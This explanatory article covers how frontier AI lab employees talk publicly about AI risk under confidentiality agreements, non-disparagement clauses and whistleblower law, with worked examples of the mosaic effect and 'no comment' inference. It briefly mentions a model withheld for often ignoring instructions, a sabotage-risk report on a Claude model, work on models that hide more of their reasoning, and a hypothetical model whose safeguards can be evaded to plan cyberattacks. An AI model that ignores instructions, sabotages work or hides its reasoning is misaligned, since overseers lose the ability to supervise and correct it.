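# Public commentary by AI lab staff: keeping statements accurate while protecting confidential information

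## Who speaks from inside AI labs, and what they must keep secret

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their employees write and speak publicly about the dangers of what they are building. Their contracts forbid them to reveal much of what they learn at work, so their comments on AI risk have to be true and not misleading without disclosing secrets, often in a few sentences. Most of what outsiders know about this difficulty comes from the employees themselves or from reporters who quote them anonymously, and it calls for the same caution as any other testimony.

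### Why insiders get a hearing

AI lab staff work with a model before its release, which is when outsiders usually first see it. They may have seen test results that are never published, and a few of them sat in the meetings where managers decided whether the model was ready. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how likely various harms are. According to the signatories, the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, which left current and former staff among the few people who could hold a lab to account.

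The signatories had a cause to advance, but their claim about hidden evidence has outside support. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence about whether the companies could control their own AI agents. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose in it. The letter's complaint about weak obligations is more dated, because California's *SB 53*, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state office.

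Staff also have leverage that outside critics lack. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that labs fear their own employees will conclude they work for the bad guys, because a lab with that reputation struggles to hire and keep talent. Wiblin is campaigning for more such pressure, so his view of its track record is sympathetic.

The audience for insiders grew very quickly in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Two colleagues who stayed then backed parts of what he had written, Fortune (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that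 "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." These concerns were already familiar within the companies. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to others, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which is based on accounts from a dozen employees at several labs, most of them anonymous.

Hubinger's 10 percent figure is an opinion and contains no company secret, but the evidence behind it may include some. A reader of his post cannot tell how much of the figure is based on published research, which anyone can check, and how much on things he has seen at work.

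### The channels, and who controls them

Employees tend to have less control over their wording in more formal channels. Control shifts to editors and organisers as formality increases, and to the employer in the most formal channels.

Forum comments are the least formal format. Many appear on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, where the employee writes the text, posts it and answers the replies. Posts on X work in much the same way but reach a far larger audience, and the author can't control which sentences other people copy and share. Marks opened his thread there by noting that he was posting in a *personal capacity*, meaning for himself and not for his employer. Employees add such disclaimers because outsiders tend to assume that a company has a *house view*, an opinion held by the company as a whole and therefore by everyone who works there. On a personal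 blog, the author still controls everything and has room for qualifications. An essay by a chief executive is harder to separate from the company's position. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay that September on slowing the pace of AI development, few readers would have taken it as only his personal opinion.

A podcast host picks the questions and edits the recording, and the guest answers live, with no chance to redraft. In a press interview, the reporter chooses which sentences to print and in what context. A newspaper or magazine editor can cut an op-ed and usually writes its headline. Companies commonly want a *communications review*, a check by press staff, before an employee publishes or gives an interview. William Saunders told TIME in June 2024 that speaking to the magazine might cost him equity worth millions, even though he had already left OpenAI's safety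 staff. David Robinson, of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, quit before publishing a harsh article about the company in The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Organisers settle the text of an open letter, and employees can only choose whether to sign it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. A copy of the signatory list saved on the day of publication shows 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and 70 signatories who left a public comment (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that a day later the count had passed 1,200 and included senior executives. Six of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter withheld their names, including everyone who still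 worked at OpenAI. That letter accused employers of silencing people, while executives from some of those employers signed the 2026 statement, so the difference does not simply show growing courage.

The research paper is the most formal channel, and the employer usually decides whether a paper or report may come out, through an internal process called *publication review*. Staff can still publish on subjects that touch their employers' plans. In Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Wall Street Journal reporters mention a 2025 paper, co-written by leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that argued for preserving a feature of current models that lets humans read their reasoning. That feature later became the subject of a bitter fight inside OpenAI.

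### What an employee promises

The basic tool is the *confidentiality agreement*, a contract that forbids an employee to reveal the employer's non-public information. Labs do not generally publish their employment contracts, but Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) shows how such terms can be worded, though those for employees may differ. It covers anything the company identifies as confidential, and also anything that "should reasonably be understood to be confidential or proprietary." It excludes information that is already public, and the duty expires after five years unless the parties renew it. The "reasonably be understood" test is hard to apply because the speaker must guess, before posting, what the company would later call reasonable. Many cautious people therefore treat everything they learned at work as *confidential by default*, keeping it secret unless someone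 has cleared it for release.

A *non-disparagement clause* goes further and forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. OpenAI's clause caused a scandal in 2024. Schimkowitz's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* relays a Washington Post report of one at Google that still applies after employees leave. By contrast, a *protected disclosure* is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which an employer may not lawfully retaliate. It must usually go to a specified recipient, such as a regulator, so a thread on X would not normally qualify. SB 53 added protections of this kind for AI staff.

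Fear of punishment also leads people to withhold lawful speech that no contract forbids, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. The researchers warned of a chilling effect among their former colleagues in a letter covered by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

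### The kinds of secret

"Confidential" covers very different things, and the reason for secrecy changes from one to the next.

| Kind of information | Example | Main reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and compute | How much computing power went into a model | Commercial; the safety case is disputed |
| Unreleased models and dates | The month of the next launch | Commercial |
| Security details | How the company guards its models against theft | Safety |
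| Hazardous findings | A way to get weapons instructions out of a model | Safety |
| Customer and legal matters | A client's data, a lawyer's advice | Duties to clients; legal privilege |
| Internal deliberation about safety policy | An argument over whether to delay a release | Disputed |

California law partly reflects this sorting. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may redact SB 53's required transparency documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, a list that does not include internal disagreement.

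In one small example of how a lab uses such labels, Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It labelled four of them intellectual property and one public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written with access to the removed passages, mostly accepted the labels, but said that one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It judged that publishing the passages would have somewhat harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. This is reassuring, but it covers only one document, which Anthropic had written for publication. METR did not assess whether the report should have included information that Anthropic shared with it in private correspondence. Most of what an employee knows is closer to that private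 information, picked up in conversation and never written up for outsiders.

It is easy to justify keeping security details and hazardous findings secret. Hardly anyone thinks an employee should describe a vulnerability in the company's defences before the company has fixed it. Outsiders may still want to know how good the defences are overall, and a lab can tell them without revealing details that would help an attacker.

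People who share a concern for safety disagree about whether labs should publish details of their training methods. *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests posted to LessWrong in 2024, reported that most of its author's peers wanted labs to publish the computing power and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) behind each release. The author was undecided. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that he had never seen a compelling argument that publishing information about pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, helps safety on balance. Opponents of publication usually worry that it lets more companies, including careless ones, build the same thing. But secrecy also protects a lab's lead over competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which motive explains it.

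Details of a model's architecture, its internal design, can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety researchers read those steps for signs of trouble. The Hindustan Times reports that during the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies discussed efforts to build models that would reason for longer while writing less of it down. Whether a particular lab is doing this is among its most valuable trade secrets, but it also directly affects whether humans will be able to supervise the resulting model. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems much like that of its own risk assessors, but excluded architecture, customer data and legally privileged material. A person familiar with past dealings between labs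 and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap between intellectual property and risk evidence leads to disputes and redactions. The source is anonymous, but the published terms of the METR arrangement fit the description.

Launch plans are commercial information, but they can also reveal safety findings when a company changes them for a safety reason. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model in September 2026 because it judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. An employee who knew of the cancellation before it became public knew both a release date and a safety finding.

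The argument over disclosing internal deliberation is about trust. When the 2024 letter appeared, Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work there depends on everyone knowing that colleagues will keep their confidences. He has a point, because people who expect to read their doubts in a newspaper will stop voicing them in meetings. Saunders told TIME that accountability requires information about an organisation's wrongdoing to get out, and that at the labs it could not. Both problems are real, but Achiam's argument is weakest where the deliberation concerns a promise the company has made to the public, because the public then has a stake in the outcome. Staff can apparently share some deliberation outside the company once they remove the technical secrets. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, says that he got OpenAI's permission to discuss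 a safety proposal with an outside researcher and shared a version without company secrets.

Sharing only harmless facts does not fully protect a secret, because someone may be able to work it out by combining several of them. This is called the *mosaic effect*. METR (2026), which handles several labs' secrets at once, has published parts of its rules on this. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda", even when both people in the conversation know which company is involved. METR also warns staff about meeting titles that show up on room displays, bets on public prediction markets, and telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a given model. If staff deny access whenever they lack it, people can infer that they have it when they decline to comment. The defence is a *consistent non-answer*, also called a Glomar response, in which the speaker refuses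 to answer a whole class of questions whatever the truth is, so that a refusal reveals nothing.

### One question on a podcast

Suppose a lab has publicly promised to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold until particular safeguards are in place. A podcast host asks an employee whether the lab will keep the promise. The employee's best evidence is an internal discussion from the week before, in which senior people argued about what the promise required.

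If the discussion went well, the employee can answer yes but cannot explain why, so the listener has only the word of someone the company pays. If it went badly, reciting the published policy would be accurate but would mislead the listener, and voicing the doubt would reveal the discussion. Declining to answer works only for someone who always declines such questions, because a refusal from someone who answered yes last year sounds like a no.

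Hatfield-Dodds described this bind from the inside in the LessWrong thread, where an outside critic also described it. After criticising Anthropic's actions, the critic had several times heard some version of "this wouldn't seem so bad if you knew what was happening behind the scenes." The critic granted that this might be true but had no way to find out.

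## Contracts and laws that limit what staff may say

An AI lab employee has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement and may also have signed a non-disparagement clause. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later led research at METR, pointed out in a comment on the 2024 LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the clause only matters for criticism based on public information, since the confidentiality agreement already forbids criticism based on confidential information.

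Suppose a former employee writes that the company released a model too early, and cites only the company's own published test results. The post reveals no secrets, so the confidentiality agreement allows it. A non-disparagement clause can still forbid it, even if every word is true. OpenAI's version covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. Derogatory statements, unlike defamatory ones, can be true. People who sign such a clause can still praise the company, so the public hears only their favourable opinions.

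For a current employee, the most immediate penalty for breaking either promise is dismissal. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure to outsiders, including leaks to the media, as misconduct, and the company has fired people it accused of mishandling information. Former employees have no job to lose, but they may still hold much of their past pay in company shares. Staff of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company allows it. Barnes recalled that OpenAI allowed sales intermittently and did not let her donate her shares or give them to another employee. A company can therefore hurt a former employee by leaving them out of the next sale, without confiscating any shares.

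A breach can also lead to a claim for damages. OpenAI's exit agreement made anyone who broke it liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. According to the LessWrong post, a critical blog post could in principle cost its writer more than they owned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. He wrote online that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence, a system that could do economically valuable work better than people. TIME reported that he then refused to sign the exit agreement, though he believed refusing would cost him his shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values those shares at nearly $2 million.

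OpenAI threatened to cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused to sign, or to stop them from selling. Vested shares are those that staff have already earned. A commenter who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was purely a non-profit and gave out no shares, pointed out that this threat could only apply to people who left after about 2019. The agreement also required signatories to keep its terms secret "now and forever", so outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for contentment.

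In May 2024, Vox published the terms. OpenAI then said it would not take back shares from people who criticised it, and it emailed some former staff about their agreements. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage for this reversal, because the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

In some emails, OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which leaves the contract in place and the signatory dependent on the company's intentions. Others released the recipient only from the non-disparagement term and from a promise not to poach staff or business. Barnes received an informal notice of this second kind. She was unsure of its legal status, because the original agreement said that only a document signed by both sides could change it. The commenter from 2017 did not feel free to say publicly that OpenAI had released them, because the release lifted the ban on criticism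 but apparently left the ban on mentioning the agreement. They wrote to the company's HR department for permission and got it, but others may have stayed quiet because of the same concern.

The LessWrong post asked former staff who were free of the terms to say so publicly, so that outsiders could infer more from the silence of the others. It identified five people who had reported a release, out of more than 500 who might have signed. The 500 is a rough figure because it came from an incomplete list of former employees, with no record of who had signed what, and several people on the list wrote in to say they never signed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, also argued that the post misread one provision as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's business, when it only stopped people from stealing its business relationships. An update to the post included his objection and said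 he might be right.

They worried most about former staff who later evaluated or regulated AI, some of them in leading positions at government safety institutes in the US and the UK. One commenter replied that people in such jobs already avoid criticising particular companies because they do not want to look partisan, so the agreement would rarely change what they said. Another answered that a regulator sometimes needs to speak out, and that an undisclosed financial reason to keep quiet matters a great deal in those cases. The first commenter accepted this.

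Barnes's account suggests that the clause had less effect on her than the scandal implied. She never thought about losing her shares, and she assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Lawyers later told her that the agreement as a whole was probably unenforceable. She wrote that it may have affected her a little, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps her promises and can be trusted with secrets. She thought that confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power and researchers' wish to stay neutral did more to keep people quiet. By informal power she meant that a lab could become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or could make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Barnes's case is unusual because METR depends on the labs for access to their models. But Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had no such ties, also told TIME that broad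 confidentiality terms made it risky to speak, apart from any non-disparagement clause.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Former employees and critics of Anthropic soon raised similar questions about its contracts. In the summer of 2024, one of its co-founders replied on LessWrong that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested shares, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He wrote that the company had come to see these terms as conflicting with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, he added, and Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

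The co-founder also expressed regret that some of the agreements were "unclear" about whether signatories could disclose them. A critic who had seen some of the agreements said this was false because they plainly forbade any mention of the clause. A researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 confirmed that his own agreement explicitly forbade this, though he thought the co-founder might not have known. Anthropic then clarified that it did not dispute having offered secret agreements. The promise about safety concerns still seemed to allow the company to enforce the clause against other kinds of criticism. When the researcher asked for a release, Anthropic freed him from the whole clause, but he could not say whether it would do the same for everyone.

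His agreement was much milder than OpenAI's. He got a cash payment for signing and had no shares to lose, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. The clause bound both sides and exempted protected disclosures under British law and reports of crimes to the police. One commenter, who had looked at severance templates for his own start-up, said they normally included non-disparagement and secrecy terms, and that an employee who refused to sign typically lost a few weeks' or months' pay. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's motives. But as with OpenAI, outsiders could not tell which former employees had promised to stay quiet.

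### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly asked for these promises when people left. Google DeepMind included a lifelong version in contracts that British staff signed while they worked there.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, made the clause public on 21 October 2026. She told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries, and that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She had worked there for three years and broke the clause because she thought the public ought to know, according to Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*, a Ukrainian report that draws on the BBC interview. Google replied that it checks its public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use rules.

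On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over the military work, posted the clause on X. He had signed it in 2024 as part of a confidentiality agreement. By his account, it "forbids any criticism forever" and makes no exception for protected disclosures, unlike the agreement the former Anthropic researcher had signed. Kirsch said he had complained about it in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

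Colleagues still at the company then checked their own contracts, and some found the same words. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that a Google executive told staff internally on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, "which included removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses."

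Existing contracts still contain the lifetime clause, and Google did not say whether it would amend them. NDTV reported that employees told the Post they wanted Google to remove the clause from those contracts too. New hires still may not disparage the company while they work there. As in the weaker of OpenAI's emails, the company promises former staff that it won't use a right it keeps.

The clause almost certainly exists. The Post read one of the contracts, Kirsch published his, and Google's spokesperson acknowledged the part about former staff by announcing its removal for new hires. Nobody outside Google knows how many people's contracts include the clause. The two current employees who spoke to the Post did so anonymously. One of them doubted that the clause was enforceable and concluded that it must be meant to intimidate people.

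### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

In June 2024, a few weeks after the OpenAI scandal, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others published the "Right to Warn" letter. It asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Stop asking employees to sign non-disparagement agreements.
2. Create a process through which employees can raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent watchdog groups.
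3. Foster a culture of open criticism.
4. Do not retaliate against employees who go public after they have tried those channels and failed.

The three cases above suggest that the companies have moved furthest on the first principle. The fourth would require much more of them, because it would protect someone who warned the public, though only as a last resort. The signatories wanted these commitments from the companies because they thought the law would not protect them. Whistleblower law mostly covers people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal.

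### Who may hear a protected disclosure

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a hypothetical case that illustrates this gap. In a routine safety test, a lab finds that a new model, once someone gets around its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds protections that its own staff consider easy to evade, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee who knows this wants to tell someone.

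When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, the main protection for such a person was California's general whistleblower statute, which covers only reports of lawbreaking. It was uncertain whether the lab in their example had broken the law. They doubted that the employee would have any remedy if fired, even for a confidential report to a government agency.

California's SB 53 has since filled part of the gap. It protects an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. A blog post is not a report to any of these recipients, so the act does not protect it. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,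 or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attacks in the example might not meet that threshold. The act also protects only employees whose job includes managing such risks, which could exclude an engineer on another team who saw the results.

Protection under federal securities law also depends on who receives the report. The Dodd-Frank Act protects whistleblowers who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the act's ban on retaliation does not cover people who report only inside their company, a limit that AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns AI staff about. So an employee who goes to a manager first may be worse protected than one who goes straight to the regulator. The SEC can also pay for useful information, and Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion in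 awards to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. But the report has to concern a violation of securities law, which might include misleading investors about a safety test but would not include a general fear about where AI is heading.

US labour law protects most employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, sometimes even when they do it publicly. This could protect a group of staff who object to the terms of their contracts, but it is much less likely to protect one researcher who warns the public about a model.

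In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement that would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. Google's lifetime clause therefore cannot block such a disclosure, even though, according to Kirsch, it contains no exception. A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed failures, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety.

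A public post can qualify for protection in Britain, but section 43G of the same act adds conditions. The worker must reasonably believe the claims to be substantially true and must not speak for personal gain. Usually they must also have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The employee in the cyberattack example might meet these conditions. An employee who thinks that Google should not sell AI to armies probably would not, because that is an objection to a lawful policy and the act protects information about wrongdoing. Most public commentary on AI risk is opinion of this kind, so section 43J does not prevent a non-disparagement clause from restricting it.

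### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill with support from both parties, on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report breaches of federal law on AI, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The employee in the cyberattack example would no longer need to prove that the lab had broken a law. The bill would also make any contract that waives these rights unenforceable nationwide.

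The bill would protect reports made to government officials or inside the company. According to Bullock and Arnold, it would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably not warnings about highly speculative future harms. They support this limit because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee give trade secrets to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. That worry is reasonable for technical secrets, but it is a weaker reason to exclude public warnings that contain none, and the bill does not distinguish between the two. Congress would therefore grant much of the Right to Warn letter's second principle and none of its fourth.

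In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the bill before passing it.

Even under a wider law, whistleblowers would find it hard to prove why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections played no part in the firing. She denies the accusation. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can determine why she was fired.

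### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

A company can promise more than the law requires. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy, which it replaced with a much longer version on 12 January 2026. Staff may report misconduct or an "AI safety concern", which includes gaps in pre-release testing and failures to follow the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. They can report to their manager, the compliance team or an anonymous hotline, or to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The outside authorities listed in the policy include the SEC, the federal labour board, Congress and the California Attorney General. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith.

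Journalists and the general public are not on that list. In the notice that accompanied the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in a protected disclosure. OpenAI justified this by the importance of its technology to US national security. A post based on public facts reveals no trade secret, so the ban does not apply to it, but the policy does not guarantee protection for the post's author either.

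Staff in the European Union have somewhat more freedom to speak publicly. According to an appendix to the policy, EU law may protect a disclosure to the media or civil society groups if the employee has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if they reasonably expect that a report to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The disclosure must normally concern a possible breach of EU law. An OpenAI employee in Ireland might therefore have legal protection for a post that could get a colleague in San Francisco fired.

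AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed the policy and called it the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published. OpenAI had fully or partly adopted eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. AIWI has an interest in the subject, and Karl Koch, who helps lead it, co-wrote a call for a wider federal law. But readers can confirm its main criticism from the policy itself, which contains no language making the promise against retaliation legally binding beyond what statutes already require. US technology companies typically employ people "at will", which means they can dismiss them without giving a reason, and such terms usually override a promise in a policy document.

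AIWI also cites research that people who reported internally account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that using approved channels does not guarantee protection from retaliation. AIWI says internal reporting may increase the risk, but the figure alone cannot establish that, because most people who report anything probably start inside their company. At the time of the January 2026 review, Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its own safety rules, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable.

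### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The reported restrictions on employees who hold shares are unusual, but they concern selling rather than speech. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that, most employees must set the number of shares, price and date of a sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling.

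No comparable reports describe new limits on what staff at Anthropic or OpenAI could say before an offering, and people at Anthropic kept speaking publicly. Dario Amodei published his September essay on slowing AI development while the company's confidential filing with the SEC was pending. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation that the essay would require Anthropic to amend the filing, a step a securities-law expert called routine. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks posted their warnings that month. Amodei wrote on X again in October about holding back a model, and he published a second essay eleven days after trading began, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. OpenAI had also filed for an offering but dropped its plans to list in 2026.

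The selling rules may still affect public comment indirectly. According to Mint, they are partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive business information more openly with staff, since employees who have already committed to their trades cannot profit from what they hear. If that works, more Anthropic employees will know facts that could move its share price and will have to keep those facts out of anything they write.

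## How confidentiality gets in the way of accuracy

In a 2024 list of requests, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic should probably encourage its staff to tell outsiders what they thought about AI risk and the company's conduct, provided they shared no secrets and made clear that they were not speaking for Anthropic. Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied on LessWrong that he already felt welcome to do this and often did. But he said that avoiding inaccurate or misleading statements while also keeping confidences took "way more effort than you might think", and that he had redrafted that remark after showing it to colleagues.

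He asked his readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they could not reveal anything about LessWrong, anything they had learned from it, or anything "even just informative about" it. They would need a public source independent of the site for every claim, and for any term or concept that might tell an informed listener something about LessWrong. They would also have to find new analogies.

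Each of the three conditions covers more than the one before. For a lab employee, "about" covers the company's launch dates and test results. "Learned from" adds facts about the wider world, such as a general weakness in a training method that the employee read about in an internal report. "Informative about" adds remarks that contain no facts about the company. If most researchers worry about some technical obstacle and the employee conspicuously doesn't, an informed listener may guess that the lab has overcome it.

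Another commenter, who works in policy, supported Hatfield-Dodds and wrote that people who have never worked in a field such as national defence "probably radically underestimate" the friction. Others thought the strain came from having a weak case to defend. Although outsiders can't measure how long Hatfield-Dodds's drafts take, they can work out how secrecy interferes with accuracy, mostly with simple arithmetic.

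### Harmless facts that add up

The mosaic effect is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine a lab that wants to hide how much computing it used to train its latest model. A chip maker announces that it has sold the lab 20,000 chips, and its public specifications give each chip a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a conference, one of the lab's engineers mentions that its training runs reach about 40 percent of that speed. Months later, another employee says on a podcast that training the model took 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Anyone who assumes that the lab used all the chips can now multiply:

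20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The podcast guest revealed only a number of days, but someone could complete the calculation by combining it with two earlier statements that the guest may never have heard of. To be safe, the guest would have had to check that sentence against everything the company, its staff and its suppliers had said in public, and guess what any of them might say next year.

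Leaving out one of the facts, or making it vaguer, would have done little to protect the secret. If the engineer had kept quiet, an outsider who assumed a figure between 30 and 50 percent would have put the total between 4.7 × 10²⁵ and 7.8 × 10²⁵. If the podcast guest had said "a few months", a listener who took that to mean anything from 60 to 150 days would still have put the total between about 4 × 10²⁵ and 10 × 10²⁵. A phrase vague enough to protect the secret, such as "quite a while", gives the listener almost no information. Careful employees therefore blur or drop the details that would let readers check what they say.

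The US government has long used the same reasoning, known as the mosaic theory, to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) traces how federal agencies relied on the theory more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pozen considered it "essentially valid" but objected that agencies had applied it in ways nobody could disprove. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) also thought it uncontroversial that small facts can add up, and noted that people usually raise the point to win an argument.

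A lab could stretch the theory in the same way, since almost any fact might be the missing piece of something. One fair test is to ask whoever wants to block a statement to name the other pieces, at least to colleagues, and show what they reveal together. Someone at the imaginary lab could easily do this for the 90 days, but would find it much harder for a remark that managers often overrule the safety team.

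### When "no comment" is an answer

People also draw conclusions from what staff decline to say. Suppose outsiders think a rumour that a lab has delayed its next model is 20 percent likely to be true. Suppose also that the lab's staff always decline to comment on true rumours of this kind, but deny false ones 90 percent of the time and otherwise decline to comment because they are too busy or too wary. Out of 100 such rumours, staff would decline to comment on all 20 true ones and 8 of the 80 false ones. Since 20 of those 28 refusals concern true rumours, a "no comment" should raise an outsider's estimate from 20 percent to about 71 percent.

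The size of the jump depends on how often staff deny the false rumours:

| How often staff deny a false rumour | Probability that the rumour is true after "no comment" |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 71 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | 22 percent |
| Never | 20 percent |

The bottom row is the consistent non-answer, which leaves outsiders where they started.

The practice is also called the Glomar response, after the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used to look for a sunken Soviet submarine. In the 1970s, the reporter Harriet Ann Phillippi asked for records about it, and the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed. MuckRock's *Glomar Denial* explains that even a denial can sometimes provide clues to a secret. Information about the project had already leaked when Phillippi made her request, but according to the Office of Government Information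 Services (2024), the leak did not count as an official acknowledgement, whereas a confirmation from the CIA would have. Lab employees are in a similar position when a newspaper prints one of their company's secrets. Readers may only half believe the report, and an employee who confirms it removes their doubt.

The FBI tells people not to infer anything from its refusals. In a letter quoted in *Greenspan vs USA* (2025), it called its refusal a "standard response" that "should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist". An Anthropic employee did something similar on LessWrong when inviting suggestions about what the company should do differently. The employee promised to read all of them but said they would probably reply to none, to avoid revealing anything private. Because this warning came first, people could learn little from which suggestions went unanswered.

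A consistent non-answer works well only if everyone at the company gives it. If staff slip and deny a false rumour 10 percent of the time, one refusal to comment barely changes the probability that the rumour is true, as the table shows. But if ten employees independently decline to comment, that probability rises to about 42 percent.

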